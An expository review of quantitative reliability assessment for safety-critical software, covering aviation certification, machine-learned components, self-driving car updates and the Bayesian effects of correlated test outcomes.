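Bloomfield and Rushby report that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million flights by 2019. At 90 minutes per flight, that is about 225 million hours. Even if software had caused no catastrophic failure in those hours, the classical calculation would support only a rate below one in 75 million hours with 95% confidence. A very large fleet can therefore fly for decades without showing that its software meets the billion-hour requirement, and the calculation does not account for changes made to the software during that time.

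Certified software with a good record may still contain faults that the rest of the aircraft has so far made harmless. Flight control software recalculates its commands many times a second, so if a rare fault spoils one calculation, the next few usually correct the effect. Redundant computers that vote on their outputs can also hide small faults. Bloomfield and Rushby offer this as one reason aircraft are safer than their own calculations suggest. They also mention a more robust version of the argument, in which the software is either fault-free or has only a minuscule chance of failing.

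A serious fault can stay hidden for millions of flight hours. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent brief false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight control computers used an algorithm to filter out such spikes, but it could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The bureau called this a design limitation, since the fault was in the algorithm itself rather than in how it was coded. The bureau knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. At that rate, a 10,000-hour test would have had about a 0.04% chance of revealing the fault.

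Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, criticised the reliance on one sensor and found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct an unwanted MCAS command quickly, it had classified such a malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the billion-hour limit did not apply.

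Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the crashes do not refute their explanation, because Boeing had followed neither the letter nor the spirit of the established safety requirements and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had supervised it weakly. They conclude that the method works only in a genuine safety culture. But an assessor can't always tell beforehand whether a manufacturer has one, so when choosing $P_0$ the assessor has to allow for the chance that the company did not follow the requirements and the regulator did not notice.

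Both accidents also show that compliance with DO-178C supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. Developers who follow it start from requirements for the aircraft system and show that the software meets them. Separate guidance, ARP4754, covers the development of the system and its requirements. An assessor can be nearly certain that the software meets its requirements and still seriously doubt that those requirements are safe.

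When a failure reveals a fault, regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. This makes aviation less fragile than the simplest form of confidence bootstrapping, in which a single mishap reduces the guarantee to zero. But if the fleet keeps flying, another aircraft can crash before the fault is repaired, as happened with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second.

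### Can compliance be turned into a probability?

The explanation depends on a $P_0$ of at least about 0.9, and nobody has established that DO-178C provides it. In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to find out. One was to ask certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The other was to count systems in service that had never had such a failure.

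Counting would give only a rough answer, because there are few comparable aircraft types. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 types had finished their service lives and one had a critical software fault. With no other information, the chance that the next type has no such fault would be 20/22, or 91%. That is about what the argument needs, but a second faulty type among the 20 would lower it to 86%.

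Another way to get the probability is to build it up from the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0*, arranges the case as a tree of claims in which each claim must follow logically from the claims below it, with evidence at the bottom. The assessor separates what the evidence measures from the claim it is meant to support. For example, "the tests reached the required coverage" is a measurement, while "the program contains no unreachable code" is a useful claim that needs a further argument. The assessor also asks how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, since evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't support the claim. People then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step might be wrong, and calculate a probability only once they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

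In the original version, the assessor multiplied the probabilities of the supporting claims to get the probability of the claim above them. If 50 independent claims each have a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of only 61%. Each claim would need about 99.8% for the conclusion to reach 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2022 that it might be hard to reach 90% with such methods, and expected people to make the final decision by judging the whole case.

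In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the multiplication for general use, because it nearly always gives a very low result, whatever the argument. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several supports, so two different kinds of check on the same fault, for example, can raise confidence instead of lowering it. They still describe the results as subjective judgements, but think these can be combined with a record of failure-free operation to give credible worst-case estimates of reliability.

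Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the examples that each method's inventors had used. Bloomfield and Rushby think the methods failed because they used probability to judge whether an argument was logically sound, which Assurance 2.0 checks separately. That separate check may protect Assurance 2.0 from the same errors, but it does not show that software given a 90% chance of being fault-free is fault-free nine times out of ten. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, treats the numbers as useful mainly for comparing arguments, even if they cannot give an absolute probability. CBI needs an absolute probability, because the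 chance of failure-free operation it can guarantee over a long future is hardly higher than $P_0$.

### Aircraft functions that learn from data

Machine learning removes much of the evidence that DO-178C compliance provides. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that developers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements. Coverage tests also lose their value because every input activates all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

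The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in aviation in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover systems that assist people or work together with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

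EASA's earlier guidance introduced *learning assurance*, which extends the usual development checks to the data, the training and the finished model. Developers must also quantify how well the model will perform on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine-learned components at levels A or B, the two highest. The first edition of the international standard ED-324/ARP6983, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish in June 2026, also excludes machine-learned components at these levels because the committee could not agree on guidance for them.

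The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA worries that the planned standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished product. It expects applicants to provide evidence about the trained model, including its expected error and a statistical confidence level.

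In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They built arguments that developers had defined the right behaviour, that the system achieved it, and that anything else it did was harmless. They found the approach promising but in need of more work, and their report is not FAA policy. Even a complete argument of this kind would not supply $P_0$, because someone would still have to judge how likely each of the three claims is to be true.

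The statistical evidence regulators want is closer to an ordinary reliability test. An expected error with a confidence level puts an upper bound on how often the model is wrong, but gives no reason to think it is never wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that assessors can find reasons to think so afterwards for machine-learned systems, which may lack the structure and design that would provide them.

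At the lower levels, a bound on the failure rate may be enough. The guidance allows a level C function to fail in a way that matters about once in 100,000 hours, and developers could support that figure with about 300,000 hours of realistic simulation without a failure. For a level A function, the same calculation requires three billion hours.

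## A vehicle whose software has been updated

Developers often update a self-driving car's software, including the parts that learn from data, and each update may change how often the car fails. The old version, A, has failure probability $q_A$, and the new version, B, has failure probability $q_B$. The miles A drove without a mishap are evidence about $q_A$, but they are evidence about $q_B$ only if the assessor has some reason to believe that the update did not make the car worse.

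An assessor who ignores the miles driven before an update has to start again after each one. For someone who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, that means another 69 million miles without a death each time. Counting all the old miles could lead an assessor to approve a dangerous update because of miles driven with earlier software.

Some regulators ask instead whether the new system is at least as good as the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires a change to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no case where anyone had expressed confidence in such a claim as a number,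 and they worked out how useful that number would be.

### What "probably no worse" is worth

Their assessor holds two beliefs. One is confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old, and the other is confidence $a$ that the old version meets some bound $\varepsilon$:

$$P(q_B \le q_A) = \varphi, \qquad P(q_A \le \varepsilon) = a$$

The assessor says nothing else about the new version. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new version is no worse.

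The probability that both beliefs are true is at least $\varphi + a - 1$, or 89%, because there is at most a 10% chance that the replacement is worse than the old system and at most a 1% chance that the old system misses its bound. If both are true, the worst case is that the replacement has a pfd of 0.001. In the other 11%, nothing limits its pfd, so before any test the worst case is that it always fails. The worst-case expected pfd is therefore $0.89 \times 0.001 + 0.11$, or about 0.111, which is more than a hundred times the bound on the old system.

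Testing the replacement quickly rules out the worst of these possibilities. If $M$ stands for the 89%, then after $n$ failure-free demands the expected pfd is at most

$$\max_{z \ge \varepsilon}\; \frac{M\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-M)\,z(1-z)^n}{M(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-M)(1-z)^n}$$

$z$ is the failure probability of a bad replacement under the worst-case prior. The last column of the table includes the added assumption of a 50% belief that the old system has no faults.

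| Failure-free demands on the new system | Expected pfd, no belief in fault-freeness | Expected pfd, old system fault-free with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

Without the belief in fault-freeness, the figure never drops below 0.001, even for an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, since it could be exactly as good. The belief in fault-freeness removes this lower limit, as it does for the nuclear software. A system that is no worse than a fault-free one must itself be fault-free, so the new system has at least a 40% probability of being fault-free.

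Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, which looks cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, that distribution has a mean of about one failure in 1,000 demands, and the new system then passes 100,000 demands. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected pfd of about 0.000009, while the worst case is 0.000026, nearly three times as high.

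The shortcut is optimistic because some improvements make a system harder to assess. Suppose the new development method turns systems that would have been terrible into mediocre ones and leaves the good ones unchanged. Mediocre systems usually take longer to fail in testing than terrible ones, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it would have been under the old method.

### Two claims that sound alike

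In these calculations, the old system's operating record only justifies the belief about $q_A$. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) includes the record itself in the formula. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is about to move to another, but the same mathematics applies to a software update in a single city.

The company is 90% confident that the car's fatality rate before the update meets a target of one hundredth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the rate after the update does too. It is also 95% confident that the update did not make the car less safe. With the human rate rounded to one death per 100 million miles, a car with no earlier record would need 75.5 million death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

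The worst-case prior now has to place both rates at once, and it uses four combinations:

| Prior probability | Rate before the change | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | on target | on target |
| 5% | almost zero | just above the human rate |
| 5% | just above the human rate | just above the human rate |
| 5% | a death on every mile | on target |

These satisfy all the company's stated beliefs. A car with a given pair of rates would produce the record with probability $(1-q_A)^{n_A}(1-q_B)^{n_B}$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the miles driven before and after the change.

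Now suppose that the company instead multiplies 95% by 90% and says it is 85.5% confident both that the old car was at least as safe as a human driver and that the change did no harm. This leads to very different requirements, even though it sounds like a summary of the same beliefs. The table, calculated from Salako and colleagues' formulas, shows how many death-free miles the car needs after the change.

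| Death-free miles before the change | Miles needed if the company is 95% sure the change did no harm | Miles needed if it is 85.5% sure the old car was safe enough and the change did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 81 million | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million | 85 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 2 billion | 31 million | 108 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

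With 95% confidence that the change did no harm, at most 5% of the prior probability can go to cars that were excellent before the change and inadequate after it. The combined claim leaves 14.5% unspecified, so under the worst-case prior the old car can be excellent in every case where the new one is inadequate. More good miles before the change then weaken the case for the new car.

A low $\varphi$ has the same effect. If the company is only 80% confident that the change did no harm, which is lower than its 90% confidence in the target, the old miles can't shorten the test at all. Salako and colleagues warn assessors to base the wording on the evidence, not on which wording gives the best result.

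Even with the more useful claim, the table shows that more good driving before the change sometimes raises the requirement. The first million miles raise it from 75.5 million to 81 million, and it rises again beyond 460 million. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces both rises to the worst-case prior. The early rise occurs because the old car's first successful mile rules out the possibility that it kills someone on every mile, which the prior had paired with a new car that meets its target. The later rise occurs because a very long clean record suggests that the old car's fatality rate was almost zero, and the prior pairs that with an inadequate new car.

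Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this link, since experience doesn't usually support it. But none of the company's stated beliefs rules it out. An assessor who finds the link absurd has to say why, in a form the calculation can use.

### No worse, however good the old version was

The 2022 paper supplies such a statement, called *unconditional improvement*. The assessor has confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true failure probability is. If $\varphi$ is 95%, an assessor who learned that the old car was almost perfect would still be 95% sure that the new one was at least as good.

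This removes both oddities. As the old version's clean record grows, the guaranteed confidence in the new version rises steadily towards a limit. After $n$ failure-free demands on the new version, the limit is

$$C = \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-b)^n}$$

where $b$ is the bound to be demonstrated. This is the formula for a single car with no earlier record, except that $\varphi$ has replaced $a$. An unlimited record from before the change can therefore do no more than raise the assessor's starting confidence from $a$ to $\varphi$.

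In the two-city example, the starting confidence rises from 90% to 95%, the level the company needs, so in principle it could skip further testing. To reach 99% confidence, it would need 167 million death-free miles after the change, compared with 242 million if it ignored the earlier record. The theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't show how much of this benefit a record of a given length provides.

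Unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor that can only trigger the safe action. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its pfd cannot be higher, whatever the old pfd was. Some doubt remains because adding the monitor may introduce a design fault.

The assumption that safety has not declined is harder to defend when a new system replaces the old one. Suppose an assessor knows from past projects that a system built with a newer method is no worse than one built with the older method in 95% of random pairings. The chance that the new system is no worse than this particular old one can still be lower than 95%. If the old system has turned out exceptionally good, its replacement is more likely to be ordinary, and therefore worse.

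### Carrying over a belief in fault-freeness

An update also interrupts confidence bootstrapping, because the confidence horizon is a multiple of the record so far. If a fleet manager was 92% sure that version A had no faults and is 98% sure that version B is no worse, the manager can be at least 90% sure that version B has no faults. For a manager who requires 95% confidence, the drop from 92% to 90% shortens the horizon from five times the record to three. If only the miles driven since the update are counted, the record also restarts from zero, and the fleet would have to shrink or stop.

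In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) combine prior confidence in fault-freeness with the operating record from before the change. They show that the old record can add substantially to confidence in the new version, especially while the new version has little operating experience. How much it adds depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did no harm, and even a long record can add only a limited amount.

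### A new city or another season

Moving an unchanged car to a new environment is mathematically the same problem, except that the belief is "the new environment is no harder" instead of "the new version is no worse". Littlewood and colleagues mention a case in which this belief was wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, which flew differently enough to make the software fail.

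The belief can be argued by sorting demands into types. If the car fails on a proportion $q_i$ of demands of type $i$, and that type makes up a share $t_i$ of all demands, then its overall failure probability is

$$q = \sum_i t_i\, q_i$$

Moving the car to a new environment changes the share of each demand type. If the types on which the car fails most become less common and the $q_i$ stay the same, then $q$ must fall. This is why developers can use results from a deliberately stressful test track as evidence about ordinary roads.

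In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to a car that has driven through autumn and winter and continues in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. This is their basis for 90% confidence that the warmer months are no harder than the colder ones, to which they add 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. The claim is that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.

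The benefit is small. With 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, Salako and colleagues' formula guarantees 83% confidence if the car has no winter record and 85% if it also has 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an increase from 84% to 90%, but 90% can't be a guaranteed minimum, because the prior that gives 85% is consistent with every belief they state.

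The step from 14% and 9% to 90% confidence is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the car handles each type of scenario as well in summer as in winter. Suppose the car fails in five of every 10,000 difficult scenarios and one of every 10,000 easy ones. Its overall failure rate drops from 1.56 per 10,000 in winter to 1.36 in summer. But if glare from the sun raises the failure rate in easy summer scenarios by a quarter, the overall summer rate becomes 1.59, which is higher than the winter rate. For a car that relies on machine learning, the developers may not know in advance which scenarios are difficult.

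### Can anyone say this of a retrained network?

Developers usually retrain a neural network to improve its average performance, but the new network may fail in situations that the old one handled correctly. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change made to improve a car's performance need not make it safer, and they leave such changes for future work.

Let $f$ be the probability that a random scenario is one that the old network failed and the new one handles, and $r$ the probability that it is one that the old network handled and the new one fails. Then

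$$q_B = q_A - f + r$$

Suppose the old network fails 100 of a million simulated scenarios. Retraining fixes 60 of these failures and introduces 20 new ones, so the new network fails 60. If the simulator generates scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, and all the failures are equally serious, this is good evidence of an improvement. But the 60 fixed failures may be scraped bumpers and the 20 new ones collisions with pedestrians at night. An assessor therefore has to compare the networks on the specific mishap in question, which will leave far fewer cases.

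The equation also shows why unconditional improvement is hard to claim for a retrained network. Retraining can't fix more failures than the old network had, so $f$ is never larger than $q_A$, but $r$ can be. If retraining breaks one scenario in 100,000, a network that used to fail once in 10,000 can still improve a great deal, but one that used to fail once in a million will become about ten times worse, even if retraining fixes every old failure.

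The better the old network was, the more likely it is that retraining made it worse. A long clean record is evidence that the old network was very good, so it also reduces confidence that the update was harmless. An excellent old version followed by an inadequate new one is a realistic possibility here, though it looked absurd in the worst-case prior. The argument for an added safety monitor doesn't apply either, because retraining changes the old behaviour instead of leaving it in place. A monitor already in the car may also face different situations after retraining.

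A company can hardly base $\varphi$ on its earlier updates, because it can hardly know that they did no harm. At the rate of injury crashes in Waymo's record, each of two versions would have to drive about 330 million miles for the company to have an even chance of detecting that one had 20% more injury crashes than the other. No version drives that far before the next one replaces it. If the company did know that its last 18 updates had all been harmless, and knew nothing else, the chance that the next one is harmless would be 19/20, or 95%.

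Developers therefore rely on *regression tests*, running the new version on a stored collection of scenarios, often including ones that earlier versions failed. These tests are good at catching the return of a known fault but poor for estimating $q_B$, because developers know the scenarios and keep working on the software until it passes. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* makes this point about ordinary software, where changes to a program depend on the results of earlier tests, so any estimate based on repeating those tests is biased.

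It recommends running both versions on new inputs, chosen at random to match real use, with the old version as a reference. People then need to examine only the cases where the two behave differently. For a car, this would give a direct estimate of $r$. If the new version drove 300 million simulated miles without a fatal crash that the old one would have avoided, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that $r$ is below one in 100 million miles.

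This supports a claim that the new version is not much worse than the old one, which is easier to justify than a claim that it is no worse. But even if the old version was 100 times as safe as a human driver, a limit on $r$ of one in 100 million miles shows only that the new version is roughly as safe as a human. To show that it is at least nine times as safe as a human, the developers would need about three billion simulated miles without a new fatal crash, and a simulator that reproduces the rare situations in which the two versions differ.

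### "Proven in use"

In safety standards, a *proven in use* argument is one based on past operation. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, allows such an argument only if the record comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. Under that rule, a vehicle's past record no longer counts after any software update or change of city. Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably call this too strict, since small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically, though they can.

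ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also provides for proven-in-use arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that neither standard specifies how much weight a judgement that a change did no harm should carry once new evidence arrives, and that assessors tend either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, makes the same criticism of standards and guidelines in general, and warns that this omission can lead to overconfident claims.

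Suppose an assessor was 90% confident that a car met the hundredfold target, and the car then drove 460 million miles without a death before its software was updated. Confidence that the updated car is at least as safe as a human driver stays at 90% if the assessor discards that record, and rises to 99.9% if the assessor counts every mile. With unconditional improvement and 95% confidence that the update did no harm, that confidence can be at most 95%, so almost all of the remaining doubt is about the update.

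For a well-understood change, such as an added monitor, the strict rule wastes evidence that an assessor could justify using. The loss is much smaller for a retrained network, because a company that can't defend a high $\varphi$ has little justification for counting the old miles.

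## Test results that influence one another

Even miles that a car drives with a single version of its software can be weaker evidence than they seem if the independence assumption fails. Easy miles tend to follow easy miles, so a car that stays in light traffic for hours records many successes that are little evidence of how it handles heavy traffic.

Suppose that a car never fails in easy traffic, fails on one mile in 100 in hard traffic, and meets hard traffic on a tenth of its miles. Overall it fails on one mile in 1,000. If easy and hard miles come in random order, as the classical calculation assumes, the car has a 5% chance of driving 3,000 miles without failing. But if conditions last so long that the whole test takes place in one kind of traffic, the car has a 90% chance of passing with the same overall failure rate, because there is a 90% chance that all the traffic is easy.

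The software itself can also make test outcomes depend on one another. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. The inputs that trigger a bug are often close together, so a system whose inputs change gradually can keep triggering it for some time.

### A model in which each outcome depends on the last

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without having to reject it. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, which has two unknowns. One is the failure probability $q$, and the other, $\lambda$, is the probability of failing again immediately after a failure. For the overall failure rate to stay at $q$, the probability of failing immediately after a success has to be $(1-\lambda)q/(1-q)$. The chance of passing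 $n$ demands in a row is therefore

$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda$ equals $q$, the outcomes are independent and the formula reduces to $(1-q)^n$. Failures cluster, and so do successes, when $\lambda$ is larger than $q$, while failures tend to occur singly when it is smaller. The table shows the formula's results for a system that fails on one demand in 1,000.

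| $\lambda$ | Pattern of failures | Chance of passing 3,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never two in a row | 5% |
| 0.001 | independent | 5% |
| 0.5 | runs of two on average | 22% |
| 0.99 | runs of 100 on average | 97% |
| 1 | all demands fail or none does | 99.9% |

Keeping failures apart makes almost no difference, because two failures in a row would be very rare anyway. Clustering makes a large difference. When $\lambda$ is 1, the result of the first demand determines the results of all the others, so a long test is no harder to pass than a short one.

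The assessor states the probability that $\lambda$ is above $q$ and the probability that it is below $q$. The remaining probability is the assessor's confidence that the test results are independent ($\lambda = q$). CBI then assigns the first two probabilities to whichever values of $q$ and $\lambda$ reduce the final confidence most.

### Why more successes can reduce confidence

Salako and Zhao's example is a nuclear protection system that may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, a target from the assessment of Sizewell B. The assessor has a complete prior for $q$, is 90% sure that outcomes are independent, and splits the other 10% equally between clustering and its opposite. The table follows from their theorem for a prior that gives 63% confidence in the target before any test.

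| Failure-free tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Worst-case confidence with 5% belief in clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 17% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | 2% |

Dividing the prior probability into 100 points helps show why confidence rises and then falls. At the start, 63 points belong to systems that meet the target and 32 to systems that miss it and fail independently. The worst-case prior assigns the last 5 to systems that miss the target and have a $\lambda$ of 1.

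Bayes' theorem multiplies each group's points by its chance of passing the tests. After 22,000 tests, the good systems have 30 points left and the bad independent ones only 1.3. The clustered ones still have almost all of their 5, because a clustered system that passes the first test passes all the others. Confidence is 30 out of 36.3, or 83%. So far, testing helps because it mainly eliminates bad systems that fail independently.

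After that, hardly any of those are left to eliminate, but the good systems keep losing points. A system that fails once in 20,000 demands meets the target and has a 33% chance of passing 22,000 tests, but practically no chance of passing a million. By then the good systems have about one point left and the clustered systems have 5, so the good systems' share is 17%. Most of the good systems would probably have failed at least once in a million tests, so clustering explains the record better.

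A defective test could produce the same record as a system that either always fails or never fails. The test cases may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the inputs that trigger the bug, or the program that judges the outputs may miss failures. In each case, the system would keep passing for as long as testing continued. The 5% is therefore mostly the assessor's doubt about the test itself, which only evidence from outside the test record can reduce. For example, engineers could plant known faults in a copy of the software and check that the test finds them.

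How soon confidence falls depends on how much probability the prior assigns to very small failure rates. Another of Salako and Zhao's priors has the same average failure rate, one in 10,000 demands, but assigns 42% probability to rates below one in ten million. With the same 5% belief in clustering, it still supports about 91% confidence after a million tests.

### What a belief in fault-freeness changes

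In their paper on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao replaced the complete prior with a partial one. The assessor states only the probability that the system meets an engineering target and the two probabilities about $\lambda$. If the target is a small but non-zero failure rate, any belief in clustering still eventually drives confidence to zero.

If the target is fault-freeness, confidence never falls, because a fault-free system passes every test. But it no longer approaches certainty. With prior probability $P_0$ that the system has no faults and probability $\varphi_2$ that $\lambda$ exceeds $q$, confidence in a bound $b$ rises towards

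$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-b)\,\varphi_2}$$

For a $P_0$ of 70% and a 5% belief in clustering, confidence cannot exceed 93%. To reach 99%, an assessor has to reduce the belief in clustering to below about 0.7% before the test starts, because no number of successes can distinguish a fault-free system from a test that never reveals a failure.

When the system cannot be fault-free, a very small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the claim that testing supports. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and the system then passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the outcomes are independent, they can claim with 99% confidence that $q$ is at most 4.7 in 100,000. By Salako and Zhao's formula, a 0.25% belief in clustering raises this bound to 8 in 100,000, and a 0.3% belief raises it to more than one in ten.

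The jump occurs because a system exactly on target has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests. Multiplying that by the 70% prior leaves the good systems with about 26 points of probability out of 100. For 99% confidence, bad systems can have at most one point for every 99 held by good systems, or about 0.26 points here. Once the clustered systems have more than that, the assessor can reach 99% only by choosing a bound so weak that a clustered system would have had a fair chance of failing the first test.

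### When a few failures help

Salako and Zhao also applied the method to self-driving cars, treating each mile as one demand and a death as a failure. They kept the hundredfold target and the lower limit of $10^{-15}$ from the road-testing example, and rounded the human rate to one death per 100 million miles. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure the car meets the target.

At distances that a test fleet could cover, a slight doubt about independence makes little difference. A 1% belief in clustering raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 75.5 million death-free miles to 89 million. But with a 5% belief, no distance is enough for 95% confidence.

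Salako and Zhao found that, at much greater distances, a record with a few deaths can support more confidence than one with none. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the effect for a 1% belief in clustering.

| Total miles | Confidence with no deaths | Confidence with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99% | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 97% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.4% | 94% |

One death followed by a safe mile proves that $\lambda$ is not 1, since $\lambda = 1$ would have made every later mile fatal too. A bad car must now have some chance of a new death after each safe mile, so a long run of safe miles is again evidence that the car is not bad. Deaths on consecutive miles are weaker evidence against clustering, so the car then needs even more safe miles. If the assessor thinks clustering is at least as likely as the car meeting its target, a single isolated death permanently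 reduces confidence to zero. This is because the worst-case prior can then assign $\lambda = 1$ to every good car, and no car with $\lambda = 1$ could have produced an isolated death.

Salako and Zhao conclude that confidence after a few failures eventually approaches certainty, but their formulas do not support this in the very long run if even a good car sometimes fails. In the example with one death, confidence peaks at about 96% after 115 billion miles and falls to about 1% by 200 billion. By then, a car exactly on target would be expected to have caused 20 deaths, and the chance that it caused only one is about 4 in 100 million. For a bad car whose deaths come in long runs, that chance can be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

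These distances are hundreds of times Waymo's driverless record, so the result has little direct use for licensing cars. It matters more where engineers can easily run many tests, such as millions of simulated demands. A detected failure is at least evidence that the test can detect failures.

### A model with three outcomes

Klotz's model treats all failures alike, although the results that follow may be quite different after a safety monitor brakes for no reason than after it misses a pedestrian. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), which is mainly about failure records that lack detail, examines whether a model that separates these failures leads to different conclusions. In this model, a classifier can succeed, raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and the probabilities for its next decision depend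 on which of the three has just happened.

The claim is that at most one decision in 100 is wrong, and the engineering target is one in 10,000. The assessor states how likely the classifier is to meet the target, both overall and immediately after each kind of outcome, and how likely the decisions are to be independent. Each kind of failure also has a minimum probability of one in a billion. For records without failures, Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence these conditions allow.

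The model that assumes independence gave the highest confidence. In every model that allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence first rose and later fell, with the worst-case confidence tending to zero. The stronger the prior confidence that the system met its target and that the test results were independent, the longer the results stayed close to those of the independence model. Salako and Muhammad attribute the decline to persistent operating conditions, which give even a poor classifier long stretches of easy decisions.

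The fall in confidence is therefore not limited to Klotz's two-outcome model, but it still depends on extreme possibilities. For a classifier that is wrong once in 100 decisions, the stated minimums allow a failure to follow as few as two in a billion successes, but the failures would then have to come in runs averaging about five million.

### When independence is good enough

An assessor who can rule out long runs of failures recovers most of the confidence lost when test results influence one another. In Klotz's model, if runs of failures average no more than two, a system with a failure rate just above the bound still fails after a success about half as often as it would if outcomes were independent. The classical test for a bound of one failure in 1,000 demands then needs about 6,000 successes instead of 3,000. If the average run can be as long as ten, the test needs about 30,000.

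Such a limit is often justifiable for serious mishaps. A reactor protection system rarely has to act, and Salako and Zhao accept independence as a reasonable assumption when the software and its surroundings effectively return to the same starting state between demands. A car stops driving after a fatal crash, so a long run of fatal crashes would require many cars to fail in the same conditions.

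The assessor could also count a whole trip as one demand, since Salako and Zhao allow one "execution" to cover everything the software does over a period of time or a distance. Links between miles within a trip then no longer matter, and the test need not be longer. If trips average ten miles, a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles becomes roughly one in 100 trips, and the 300 failure-free trips needed to support it still add up to 3,000 miles. But trips on the same day or along the same route may still resemble one another.

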